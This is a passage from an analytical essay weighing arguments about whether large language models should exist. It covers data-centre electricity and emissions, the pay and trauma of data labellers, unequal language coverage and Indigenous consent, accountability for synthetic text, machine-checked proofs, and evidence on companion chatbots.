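Chatbots seem to account for little of the electricity that AI data centres use. Ritchie assumes that people send 10 billion text queries a day and that each uses 1 Wh, which is a generous allowance. This comes to 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, or about 2% of the 155 terawatt-hours that AI data centres used in 2025. Companies do not publish what the other 98% is for. Ritchie thinks it most likely powers AI across the internet, in search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, moderation and translation. Some of those systems are not language models, so critics cannot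 simply attribute all 155 terawatt-hours to LLMs.

### Totals and local effects

The most widely used totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency projects that they will use about 950 by 2030. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The agency expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, which would still be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation.

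These shares are much higher in some places. Ritchie notes that data centres take more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's. The evidence on household bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study in which the American states with the most data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average, because a utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But in early 2026, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Other observers blame poor forecasts by the regional grid operator.

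The clearest local harm is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the data centre that trained Grok 4. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards. This is a much more direct case of environmental injustice than the Maldives, because it involves one company, one site and identifiable neighbours. It is also easier to fix, since xAI could have spared the neighbours by using filters or grid power and still trained the model. The harm in Memphis is therefore mainly a reason to object to how xAI powered Grok.

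### From "harmful" to "should not exist"

Defenders often point out how little energy one person's use takes. Ostrovsky calculates that an American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%. This is a good answer to someone who feels guilty about using a chatbot. But Bender and colleagues were addressing developers, whose decisions commit them to the total energy use. A company planning a 1,700-megawatt site cannot defend it by pointing out that each user's share is small.

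Comparisons with other uses of energy are fairer, because they compare totals. AI uses a few per cent of American electricity, against 12% for air conditioning and 8% for lighting, and hardly anyone thinks that air conditioning should not exist. A defender can fairly say that the argument about the Maldives applies to every use of fossil power in rich countries, and that critics should not single out language models. But most people already accept the reasons for having lights. The comparison shows that AI's energy use is not unusually large, but not that its emissions are worthwhile. Applied evenly, the argument implies that everyone should justify their energy use in proportion to its size, which is a weaker requirement than a ban.

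Another defence is that efficiency will solve the problem, as it has before. Patterson and colleagues cite a finding that data centres' energy use had grown by only 6% since 2010, while their computing capacity had risen by 550%. Oviedo and colleagues recall a 1999 forecast that the internet would use half of America's electricity by 2010, when data centres' share actually peaked at around 2%.

The rebound effect can cancel some or all of these savings, because people use more of something when greater efficiency makes it cheaper. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold a year. If every task at the AI sites had needed a tenth of the energy in 2025, a 50% rise in their electricity use would mean that they did fifteen times as much work. The real increase is uncertain because not all tasks improved equally. The growth also does not prove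 a rebound, since people use models more as the models become more capable. But total electricity use has risen despite the savings, so a developer cannot assume that a more efficient model will lower emissions.

Clean power would answer the climate argument more directly. Bender and colleagues objected that data centres take green energy away from other uses, and Strubell and colleagues argued that the energy might be better used to heat a family's home. Patterson and colleagues replied that the supply is not fixed, because Google's purchases pay for new wind and solar farms. They have a point, and technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But a contract with an existing wind farm may only change who gets credit for its power. Many developers are also building their own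 gas plants because they cannot get a grid connection soon enough. Ostrovsky estimates that the non-renewable share of data centres' power rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the American grid as a whole.

The IEA thinks proven uses of AI could save the equivalent of 3% of the world's energy consumption by 2035 if energy companies and industry overcome the barriers to adopting them. However, Ostrovsky notes that many of these savings would come from older kinds of machine learning that manage buildings and power grids. A company can't use the savings from a program that controls a heating system to justify a chatbot's emissions.

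### Systems the objection reaches and spares

The objection is strongest when a company is deciding whether to train another very large model, because the training emissions can still be avoided. Once the model exists, withdrawing it saves only the energy needed to run it. The objection also applies to heavy uses that bring little benefit or that nobody asked for, such as an AI summary that appears whenever someone opens a web page. It is much weaker against a long reasoning query that saves a researcher a week of work.

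The objection hardly applies to most of the language technology that people used before LLMs. Oviedo and colleagues report that older NLP methods can sort texts into categories with a small fraction of the energy an LLM uses. Larger models also don't always perform better. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public offices, a small version of Google's Gemma 2 ranked fifth of 39 models in performance and used 0.773 Wh per query. Reasoning models in the same test used between 1.7 and 14.3 times as much energy as other models of similar size. An office that wants to route letters to the right department has little justification for using the largest model available.

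Developing a small system can still emit a lot of carbon dioxide. Strubell and colleagues estimated that a single training run of one sentence-analysis program emitted 39 pounds. Its developers had trained versions of it 4,789 times over six months, which brought the estimate to 78,468 pounds, or about 36 tonnes. Developers also train many of today's small models to imitate a larger model's answers, as Google does with some of its cheaper Gemini models. Someone who rejects the large model on environmental grounds but accepts the small one has to decide how much of the large model's training to count against the small one.

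## Workers, unequal benefits and communities that decline

Building a chatbot takes human work as well as electricity. People write example conversations for its later training, rate its answers and label the kinds of text that a filter should block. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) discusses this labour separately from the risks that the 2021 paper covered, and calls it "ghost work" that technology firms hide so that their products seem automatic. Firms do mention this work when it lends them prestige. OpenAI, for example, advertised that 260 physicians had annotated 600,000 model outputs for ChatGPT Health.

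### Who does the work, and for how much

Some of the newer jobs call for professional skills. Software can test whether code runs but not whether advertising copy is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write standards for judging it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a woman under the pseudonym Katya who lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT and then found a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. She and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a list of everything that made the answer ideal.

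Katya liked the work, and the pay was good. But she had to install monitoring software, nobody told her whose model she was training, and the project stopped without warning after two days. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

Pay varies widely between platforms. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertised rates for work open to US residents, put jobs in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst. Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings, because workers may spend hours waiting for a task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter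 relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and only 30% were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour.

The survey is small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer a union's questions. It is better evidence that such conditions exist in a rich country than of how common they are.

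### Reading abuse in Nairobi

The best-known case comes from Kenya. Perrigo's (2023) investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, described how OpenAI built a filter for ChatGPT. Such a filter learns to recognise violence, hate speech and sexual abuse from labelled examples, which people must read and label. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing company, whose Kenyan staff read tens of thousands of lines of text for between $1.32 and $2 an hour. One of them told Perrigo of recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual scene with a child present, and called the work "torture".

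OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had contributed to the filter. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

Newer accounts are similar. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame for an AI company. He then worked a second shift as the human behind AI "sex bots", messaging lonely strangers under whatever persona an algorithm assigned. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, whose members often earn only a few dollars a day.

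Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Some of the Kenyan lawsuits concern people who moderated Facebook, so they are not evidence about language models, although the work is much the same. All this testimony establishes that the work has seriously harmed some people, but it cannot show what share of data workers it harms.

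### The system or its maker

Bad working conditions count against a system's existence only if nobody could build the system without them. Low pay does not meet this condition, because OpenAI could have paid Sama's workers more and still built ChatGPT. By Perrigo's account, OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, at a rate to Sama of $12.50 an hour, which would buy about 16,000 hours of work. Raising the workers' own pay by $10 an hour would have cost OpenAI about $160,000.

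Exposure to abuse is harder to remove, because the filter needs labelled examples however much the labellers earn. An employer can shorten shifts, pay for counselling and let people leave the task without losing their jobs, and software can do some of the first sorting. But people still have to look at the difficult cases, and some of them will suffer for it. A defender of the filter can point out that police officers and child protection workers also read terrible things to keep others safer, and hardly anyone thinks those jobs should not exist.

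The comparison holds only if data workers know what they are taking on and can get help afterwards. It also assumes that the work is necessary, and a critic can reasonably say that developers created much of the need themselves. When a model is trained on text from all over the web, its training data includes a great deal of abuse, and the filter is partly there to stop the model from reproducing it. A model trained on selected sources would probably need less filtering, but it would still need some because users can ask any capable model for abusive text. Workers' exposure to such text is therefore a reason against training LLMs on unselected web text, a weaker reason against LLMs as a class, and almost no reason against speech recognisers or spelling checkers.

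Most people who campaign on data labour want companies to treat workers better. The Data Labelers Association wants higher pay, mental health services, better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) puts the responsibility on the large technology companies, and The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) calls on multinationals to protect data workers and answer for their wellbeing. None of these demands requires the industry to close. Workers would rather keep a bad job than have none. That preference does not make the job's terms fair, but it is a reason for outsiders to be careful about calling on their behalf for the job to be abolished.

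A supplier's conduct can still justify refusing a particular product. Bender wants buyers to ask, among other things, how the data workers were treated. A university that gets no answer could refuse that supplier's chatbot until it gets one. Non-disclosure agreements make an honest answer less likely because they silence the people best placed to give it.

Better working conditions would not resolve the complaint that workers are training AI to replace people. In the American survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% their own. Even at ten times the pay, Katya would still have been teaching a model to do the work she had lost. This objection concerns what happens if the system succeeds, so it belongs with the objections to purpose. Its force depends on whether displaced workers find another source of income.

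### Which languages gain, and who can afford to build

Bender and colleagues' 2021 complaint needs updating: they said that large models mainly serve English speakers and neglect languages such as Dhivehi. Google Translate added Dhivehi in 2022, and in November 2025 Meta released a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages. A multilingual model can apply some of what it learns from large languages to small ones, so a language can now get some benefit without a large model of its own. The 2021 paper underestimated how far this would go.

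The inequality remains large. People speak about 7,000 languages, and more than 5,000 of them are not among Meta's 1,600. Developers also have far less web text to train on in languages such as Malawi's Chichewa than in English. Even when software supports a language, it may not work well in it. English speakers notice when a chatbot makes a silly mistake in English, but the Endangered Languages Project points out in its advice to developers that someone learning an ancestral language may have no speaker nearby to correct an invented sentence.

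Cost also limits who can do the research. Bender's 2026 summary of the paper lists this among the risks. Strubell and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2019, with figures from their own work. Training their sentence-analysis program once would have cost at most $175 on rented computers, but all the runs needed to develop it would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. They argued that such prices keep university researchers from testing good ideas and favour groups that already have money, and they asked governments to fund shared computers for academics.

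Since then, it has become easier to adapt models but harder to train the strongest ones. A team in Nairobi can download an open model and adapt it to Swahili on modest equipment, but it cannot train a rival to the leading chatbots and has little say over what went into the model it downloaded.

Unequal benefit is a poor argument for abolishing language technologies, because taking a translation program away from English speakers gives nothing to anyone in Malawi. It is a much better argument for directing money and researchers to neglected languages, or for making the companies that profit pay for that work. Both proposals assume that the neglected communities want the technologies that others have.

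### Languages as data for the taking

Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, challenged that assumption in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020). Bird had once held the opposing view himself, and in 2010 he and Steven Abney proposed a "universal corpus", a single machine-readable collection covering all the world's languages.

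Researchers call a language "low-resource" when they have little text or speech to train on. The term makes a shortage of data the problem, and collecting more data the obvious solution. Bird replied that Indigenous people, after generations of exploitation, often react badly to the idea that their languages are there for the taking. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In many Indigenous communities, particular people have the authority to pass on knowledge, including stories and ways of speaking.
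2. A technologist who treats that knowledge as a commodity, to collect and process elsewhere, bypasses those people and weakens their standing.
3. Colonial governments and missions did the same, and this helped to endanger the languages in the first place.
4. So a project that sets out to save a language can repeat a cause of its decline.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and whether that step is true varies from place to place. A recording trip to a community of 300, where everyone knows who may tell which story, could do the damage Bird describes. But it is hard to see how collecting another million web pages in Javanese, which has tens of millions of speakers, would undermine anybody's authority. Bird still asked technologists to work with communities, but on the communities' own aims, which may not include a speech recogniser.

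### What Te Hiku Media built and refused

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recogniser, as Donavyn Coffey reported for Wired in *Māori Are Trying to Save Their Language From Big Tech* (2021). In 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, which Te Hiku used to train the recogniser. It turned down Lionbridge, an American company that was offering money for recordings of Māori.

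Te Hiku also chose not to publish its data for anyone to use. Companies with engineers and computers are best able to exploit an open speech collection, and most Māori have neither. Te Hiku instead wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. According to the Endangered Languages Project, the licence forbids uses such as surveillance, discrimination and mining Māori data.

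The people who refused wanted the technology, but they objected to the terms and to who would own the result. A more accurate product from Lionbridge would not have changed their minds.

The refusal protected Te Hiku's own recordings but did not stop companies from using other recordings of Māori. OpenAI's list of the training data for Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, includes 1,381 hours of Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its ten days. Members of Te Hiku's team responded in 2023 with an essay titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*. A licence restricts only those who need the licensor's files, and a company that can find the language elsewhere on the web does not need them.

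### Asking before building

The Endangered Languages Project has published advice for someone who wrote in about making a free chatbot for an endangered language they did not speak. The advice opens with the Anishinaabe roboticist Danielle Boyer's view of AI for Indigenous languages: "if it can't be done right it shouldn't be done at all". Much of the rest is questions for the developer.

The first question is who asked for the tool. A developer who arrives with a finished plan can only ask the community to approve it, while one who already works with the community can ask what would be useful. Communities sometimes want a chatbot because others have one, and then spend scarce time on something that does little for their language.

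The developer next needs permission, and a legal licence may not be enough, because someone may have put recordings online under an open licence in breach of the community's own rules about who may share them. The developer should also settle who can withdraw permission later, who will own the data and the model, and what the chatbot must never disclose because it is secret or sacred. Fluent speakers have to keep testing the chatbot, since every learner matters to a small language and a bad tool teaches them mistakes. Somebody must also agree to maintain it and to put things right if, for example, it teaches a child to say something offensive to a grandparent.

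A developer who takes these questions seriously will sometimes find that the answer is no. The advice is less definite when the answer is both yes and no. It warns that a community rarely agrees on everything about its language, and recommends going slowly and having many conversations.

### When speakers disagree

Suppose a language has 400 speakers. A council of elders holds an archive of recordings and votes against letting anyone train a model on it. Some younger people who have moved to the city want an app to help them teach their children the language, and thirty of them offer to record their own voices. A developer is willing to build the app.

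The council can refuse use of the archive because its members are responsible for the recordings. Some may be of people who have died, or of stories that only certain families are allowed to tell. But the council cannot plausibly forbid a speaker to write a letter, publish a dictionary or talk to a phone in the language, because no one owns a language in a way that would allow this. So the thirty may contribute their own words, provided they leave out material that is not theirs to give.

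An app trained on thirty city voices still affects people who never contributed. If it becomes the usual way to learn the language, children may grow up speaking like its contributors, and a dialect that none of the contributors speak may fade faster. The elders therefore have a legitimate interest in how the developer presents and tests the app, even if they cannot veto it. The developer could label it as the speech of its contributors and invite the council to test it.

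The developer should not look for whichever group will say yes and call its answer the community's consent. A council's refusal also deserves less deference if the council excludes women or everyone who has moved away. The idea that one body could refuse for everyone is even less realistic in larger populations. Te Hiku belongs to the tribes of the far north and can decide about its own recordings, but it does not speak for all Māori.

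While a dispute lasts, there is good reason to lean towards waiting, because a community that withholds its recordings can still release them later. After a release, others may copy the recordings and train models on them, and no later vote can undo that.

### The cost of leaving a language out

Delaying language technology also carries a risk, because languages decline when people stop finding them useful. A teenager whose phone has no keyboard for the family's language will write to friends in the dominant language, and gradually come to think of the family's language as one for talking to grandparents. In *Digital Language Death* (2013), the linguist András Kornai estimated that fewer than 5% of the world's languages could still come into digital use, based on evidence such as the size of a language's Wikipedia and whether the language had a spelling checker.

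His figure predates today's multilingual models, and the evidence does not show that technology keeps a language alive. A language that children still speak attracts both Wikipedia editors and software, so the software may exist because the language is still in use. Families and schools probably matter more than any app. Still, being unable to use a language on a phone plausibly does it some harm, and outsiders who urge a community to refuse technology are taking a risk with that community's language, not their own.

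The argument is good against refusing all language technology, but much weaker against refusing an LLM or a particular company. A keyboard or spelling checker needs little data and no voice recordings. Te Hiku turned Lionbridge away and still gave Māori speakers a speech recogniser, but it had a radio station and thousands of willing speakers. A village with neither may have to choose between a foreign company's terms and no speech technology. If it would consent only reluctantly, that is a reason to offer it better terms.

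The advice to wait also fails when the remaining speakers are old. If the last fluent speakers of a language are a dozen people in their eighties, a delay can become permanent within a few years. The speakers can avoid this by making recordings now, under the community's control, and letting those who inherit the recordings decide whether to train a model.

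## Fluent text with no accountable author

A community that commissions its own chatbot can name someone to answer for the chatbot's mistakes. In 2021 Bender and colleagues argued that text from large models can reach readers with no such person behind it. The argument, which gave their paper its title, goes roughly like this:

1. A language model learns only from linguistic form, meaning strings of words. It has no access to what the writers were talking about or trying to do.
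2. Meaning connects words to something outside language. The model therefore cannot learn meaning, and it means nothing by the text it produces.
3. Readers treat fluent text as somebody's attempt to tell them something. They supply the meaning themselves and assume that a speaker stands behind it.
4. Often no person or organisation has taken responsibility for whether the text is true.
5. So people will believe and act on false or hateful text, and because a model can produce any amount of it, the harm will be widespread.

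One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so nothing about it made the police doubt it, but nobody had written the threat they read. In another example, an extremist group fills a message board with synthetic text so that recruits feel they are among many like-minded people. This example fits the argument less well because the extremists are responsible for the text, even though they are hard to find.

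### The octopus test

The claim about meaning comes from Bender and Koller's (2020) *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i, which is what someone uses the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. If someone in a stuffy room remarks that it is warm, a listener who opens the window has understood the intent. The intent always concerns something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world.

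In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two islanders, A and B, and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk about island life, because those replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads a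 meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has only stock replies, which are useless here. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

They held that more text would not help, since the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. They also thought that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". That prediction failed the same year, when GPT-3, which learned only from text, could add two-digit numbers. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, points out that some text-only models can also explain how to build a catapult. Practical questions were supposed to expose the octopus's lack of understanding, but models trained in much the same way now often answer them.

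Gyges also calls the definition circular. If meaning has to involve something outside language, and the training data is all language, a model cannot learn meaning, whatever it can do. Bender and Koller did give reasons for their definition, such as studies in which children failed to pick up a language from television alone. But in rival theories, a word's pattern of use is part of its meaning, and text records such patterns in great detail. Most people who know what habeas corpus is, for example, learned it by reading or hearing about it.

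Gilestro calls it the "mimicry trap" when a critic defines real intelligence so that certain candidates can never qualify, then dismisses whatever they do as imitation. Thomas Jefferson did this to Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman who wrote accomplished poetry. Her case is a good reason to distrust definitions that no performance could satisfy, but it is not evidence that language models understand anything.

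A simpler problem is that developers no longer train the leading models on text alone. They also use images, and reward models for code that runs and for proofs that a checking program accepts. Bender and Koller conceded in their 2020 paper that a collection of Java programs might include unit tests, which pair an input with the correct output, and that a learner able to interpret these would have "partial grounding". By that account, a model could conceivably learn some meaning from the training developers now use.

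### Accountability without a theory of meaning

The objection about accountability stands even if the octopus argument fails, because understanding a text and being accountable for it are separate things. A bus company answers for its timetable, though the timetable has no understanding, while the writer of an anonymous letter understands every word and answers to nobody. A model that understood everything it wrote could still leave its readers with nobody to complain to.

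*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes to a similar conclusion. It distinguishes seven claims people make when they call a model a stochastic parrot, and treats several as refuted or badly weakened, but accepts the concern about accountability as legitimate. It adds that this concern is about the social role people are willing to give a model, so it cannot show that the model is unable to reason. Salvaggio (2026), who is much more sympathetic to the 2021 paper, also treats accountability as a main concern, and describes a stochastic parrot as roughly a system that writes fluently without informed intention or accountability. But even Salvaggio finds it hard to accept the paper's statement that synthetic text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies work so hard to adjust their models to suit an imagined reader.

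The premise about understanding did give people a reason to expect mistakes, but the accountability objection may matter more as models make fewer of them. In *ChatGP-why*, a talk for students, Bender (2023) suggested that an LLM used for search is "arguably more dangerous at 95% accurate than 70%", presumably because people stop checking.

A more accurate tool can let more mistakes through if people check it less, but only up to a point. Suppose someone using a tool that is 70% accurate checks nine answers in ten and catches every mistake among them. Of 1,000 answers, 300 are wrong and 30 mistakes get through. With a tool that is 95% accurate, only 50 answers are wrong, but if the user now checks just one in ten, 45 mistakes get through. At 98%, only 20 answers are wrong, so fewer mistakes get through than at 70% even if the user checks nothing. Past that point, greater accuracy is more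 dangerous only if people begin to trust the tool with more questions, or more serious ones.

Whether anyone answers for synthetic text also depends on companies and courts. A footnote in the 2021 paper suggests asking whether the organisation deploying a system is accountable for the truth of the system's output. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

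Answering for a statement involves more than paying compensation. A person who says that a mushroom is safe to eat can also explain how they know, and can retract the claim if they learn they were wrong. No company can do this for billions of messages a day that none of its staff have read, but someone who checks a piece of synthetic text and publishes it under their own name can do it for that text. The accountability premise is therefore a good objection to releasing unchecked text, but a weak one to building the model.

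### Proofs that anyone can check

In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that it is one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe this release with some hostility in *The Industrialization of Noise*. Mathematicians also use models for more ordinary work. Idrissi (2026) asks models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs, and says in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that they still need considerable supervision.

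Mathematics is unusual because readers don't need to trust the author. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the standard definition of a formal proof: a list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from two earlier statements by a fixed rule. If the list already contains "P" and "if P then Q", the next line may be "Q". The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the list, so a program can check the proof line by line, and it matters little whether anyone is accountable for it.

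These proofs are hard to reconcile with a lecture Bender gave at Harvey Mudd College. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. A long proof is very unlikely to be correct by chance. Even a model with a 90% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others, would get all of a 200-line proof right about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Bender may have meant instead that nothing in a model's training aims at truth. That was roughly true of models trained only to predict words, but it is not true of a model that developers reward for proofs a checker accepts.

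Fewer than half of the 722 manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, by the Xena Project's count. For the others, readers still need somebody to answer for mistakes. OpenAI did so in this case, withdrawing three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

DeMillo and Lipton object to the whole enterprise. Nearly fifty years earlier, they and Alan Perlis had argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and absorbing it into their own work. This takes scarce human attention, so they call the sudden release of hundreds of dense manuscripts "industrial pollution". That is a reasonable complaint about how OpenAI published the work, but a much weaker reason to wish the problems unsolved, because mathematicians can digest a correct proof at their own pace. András Juhász makes a similar point in Proofs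 and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), where he argues for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics rather than a stock of unsolved problems.

In 2021 Bender and colleagues asked whether work on ever larger models was leading researchers "down the garden path". The models have since proved useful, so a critic who wants developers to stop can no longer argue that the benefits are speculative. But a linguist who hoped for a theory of language may still think that the field took a wrong turn, because a proof about fluid flow does not explain how anyone understands a sentence. The proof also does nothing for speakers of Javanese, who might have gained more from the smaller, well-chosen datasets that Bender and colleagues recommended.

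### What critics said in 2026

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, published in May 2026, Bender replied that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis. If so, no test score can refute it, but someone who would call a model a parrot however well it performed cannot also cite the label as a reason to expect wrong answers. A description can also be inaccurate. The 2021 paper described models as combining words "without any reference to meaning", which is at least doubtful for a model that has learned from images and running code.

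Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's writers, had taken a different position in March, arguing in *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* that the phrase refers to language models and not AI systems. By that definition, a chatbot that can search the web and run programs would not be a stochastic parrot, although it contains a language model. This makes the phrase more accurate but less useful in an argument about whether ChatGPT should exist, because people use the whole system. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio similarly retreats from the parrot image for systems made of several cooperating agents, calling them "stochastic flocks".

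Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, give the reply that depends least on what models can do. They think it is a mistake either to dismiss LLMs as parrots or to soften the critique whenever the models improve. For them the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They ask what people lose when they hand their thinking to a pattern-matching program, and whose work the program displaces. They say it particularly displaces work that women have traditionally done.

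Several mathematicians have similar worries but also respect the technology. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, calls the LLM an increasingly adept assistant for reasoning and proof, but accuses the leading American companies of trying to privatise scientific inquiry. Idrissi uses the models a great deal but is "extremely concerned" about their environmental, economic and political effects.

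Gyges goes further and argues that denying the models' abilities makes them harder to oppose. Students can hand in synthetic essays only because the essays are good enough to pass, and the Chinese government's use of LLMs to watch ethnic minorities is alarming only if it works. This seems right, and it strengthens the critique, but it also gives critics more to prove. While LLMs looked useless, any serious harm was enough to condemn them. Now a critic has to show that the harms outweigh real benefits and that nobody could reduce those harms by changing who owns the models or how companies treat the people affected.

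### Companion chatbots and the "bright line"

The paper called software that believably imitates people a "bright line", and that warning applies whether or not models understand anything. Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character in conversations that may last for months. They work because users respond to them as they would to a person. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* says that design features such as the pronoun "I" add to the illusion, and compares a companion to a child's plush toy, which nobody would call a friend without adding "imaginary". The comparison understates the problem, because a chatbot replies and its maker can earn more when users talk to it for longer.

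The best-documented case involves Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

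Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported. According to TechSpot, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue and the buyer will receive users' data, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

The bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on companies to answer for synthetic text, since a company can do this only while it exists and can pay. When it fails, injured users have to compete with its other creditors, and whatever people confided to a character may pass to a firm they never chose.

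Lawsuits involve the worst cases, so they cannot show how companion chatbots affect most users. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used one called Replika. Thirty, or 3%, reported that it had ended their suicidal thoughts. That would be an important benefit, but the survey had no comparison group and could not reach people who had stopped using the app.

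Experiments give better evidence of short-term benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. In another of their studies, the benefit continued over a week.

Results over a longer period are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

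None of these studies could detect a rare but severe harm. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial of 981 people would almost certainly include no one who was harmed, while a service with 20 million users would harm 200. The evidence is too thin to justify keeping companions from all adults, some of whom clearly value them. Barring minors is easier to defend, since they are less able to judge the risk and the known cases are serious. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to study such effects before release, but Character.AI let minors hold open-ended conversations for about three years before barring them from doing so.

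### Bender's criteria for synthetic text

In the 2023 talk, Bender asked when synthetic text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable", and proposed that a good use should meet all these conditions:

- Only the form of the language matters, or else someone can check the content thoroughly and efficiently.
- The text's fluency would not mislead anyone.
- Someone can identify and filter out biased or hateful content.
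- The text does not need to be original.
- The model's developers treated workers fairly and did not steal the training data.

*ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), a later version for a hospital audience, adds that someone must manage the privacy of any data users send. According to both talks, a person or organisation should also be clearly accountable for the content.

Bender thought that conversation practice for language learners was one of the uses that might meet her conditions. The learner wants practice in forming sentences, so it hardly matters whether the chatbot is right about a museum's opening hours. The learner also knows that the partner is a program, and nobody needs the conversation to be original. This works only in a language the model handles well, because otherwise its grammar and wording will be wrong. The condition about workers and data is the hardest to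 meet, and read strictly, it excludes most of the leading chatbots even from this low-risk use. Bender also left open whether such uses justify their environmental and social harm.

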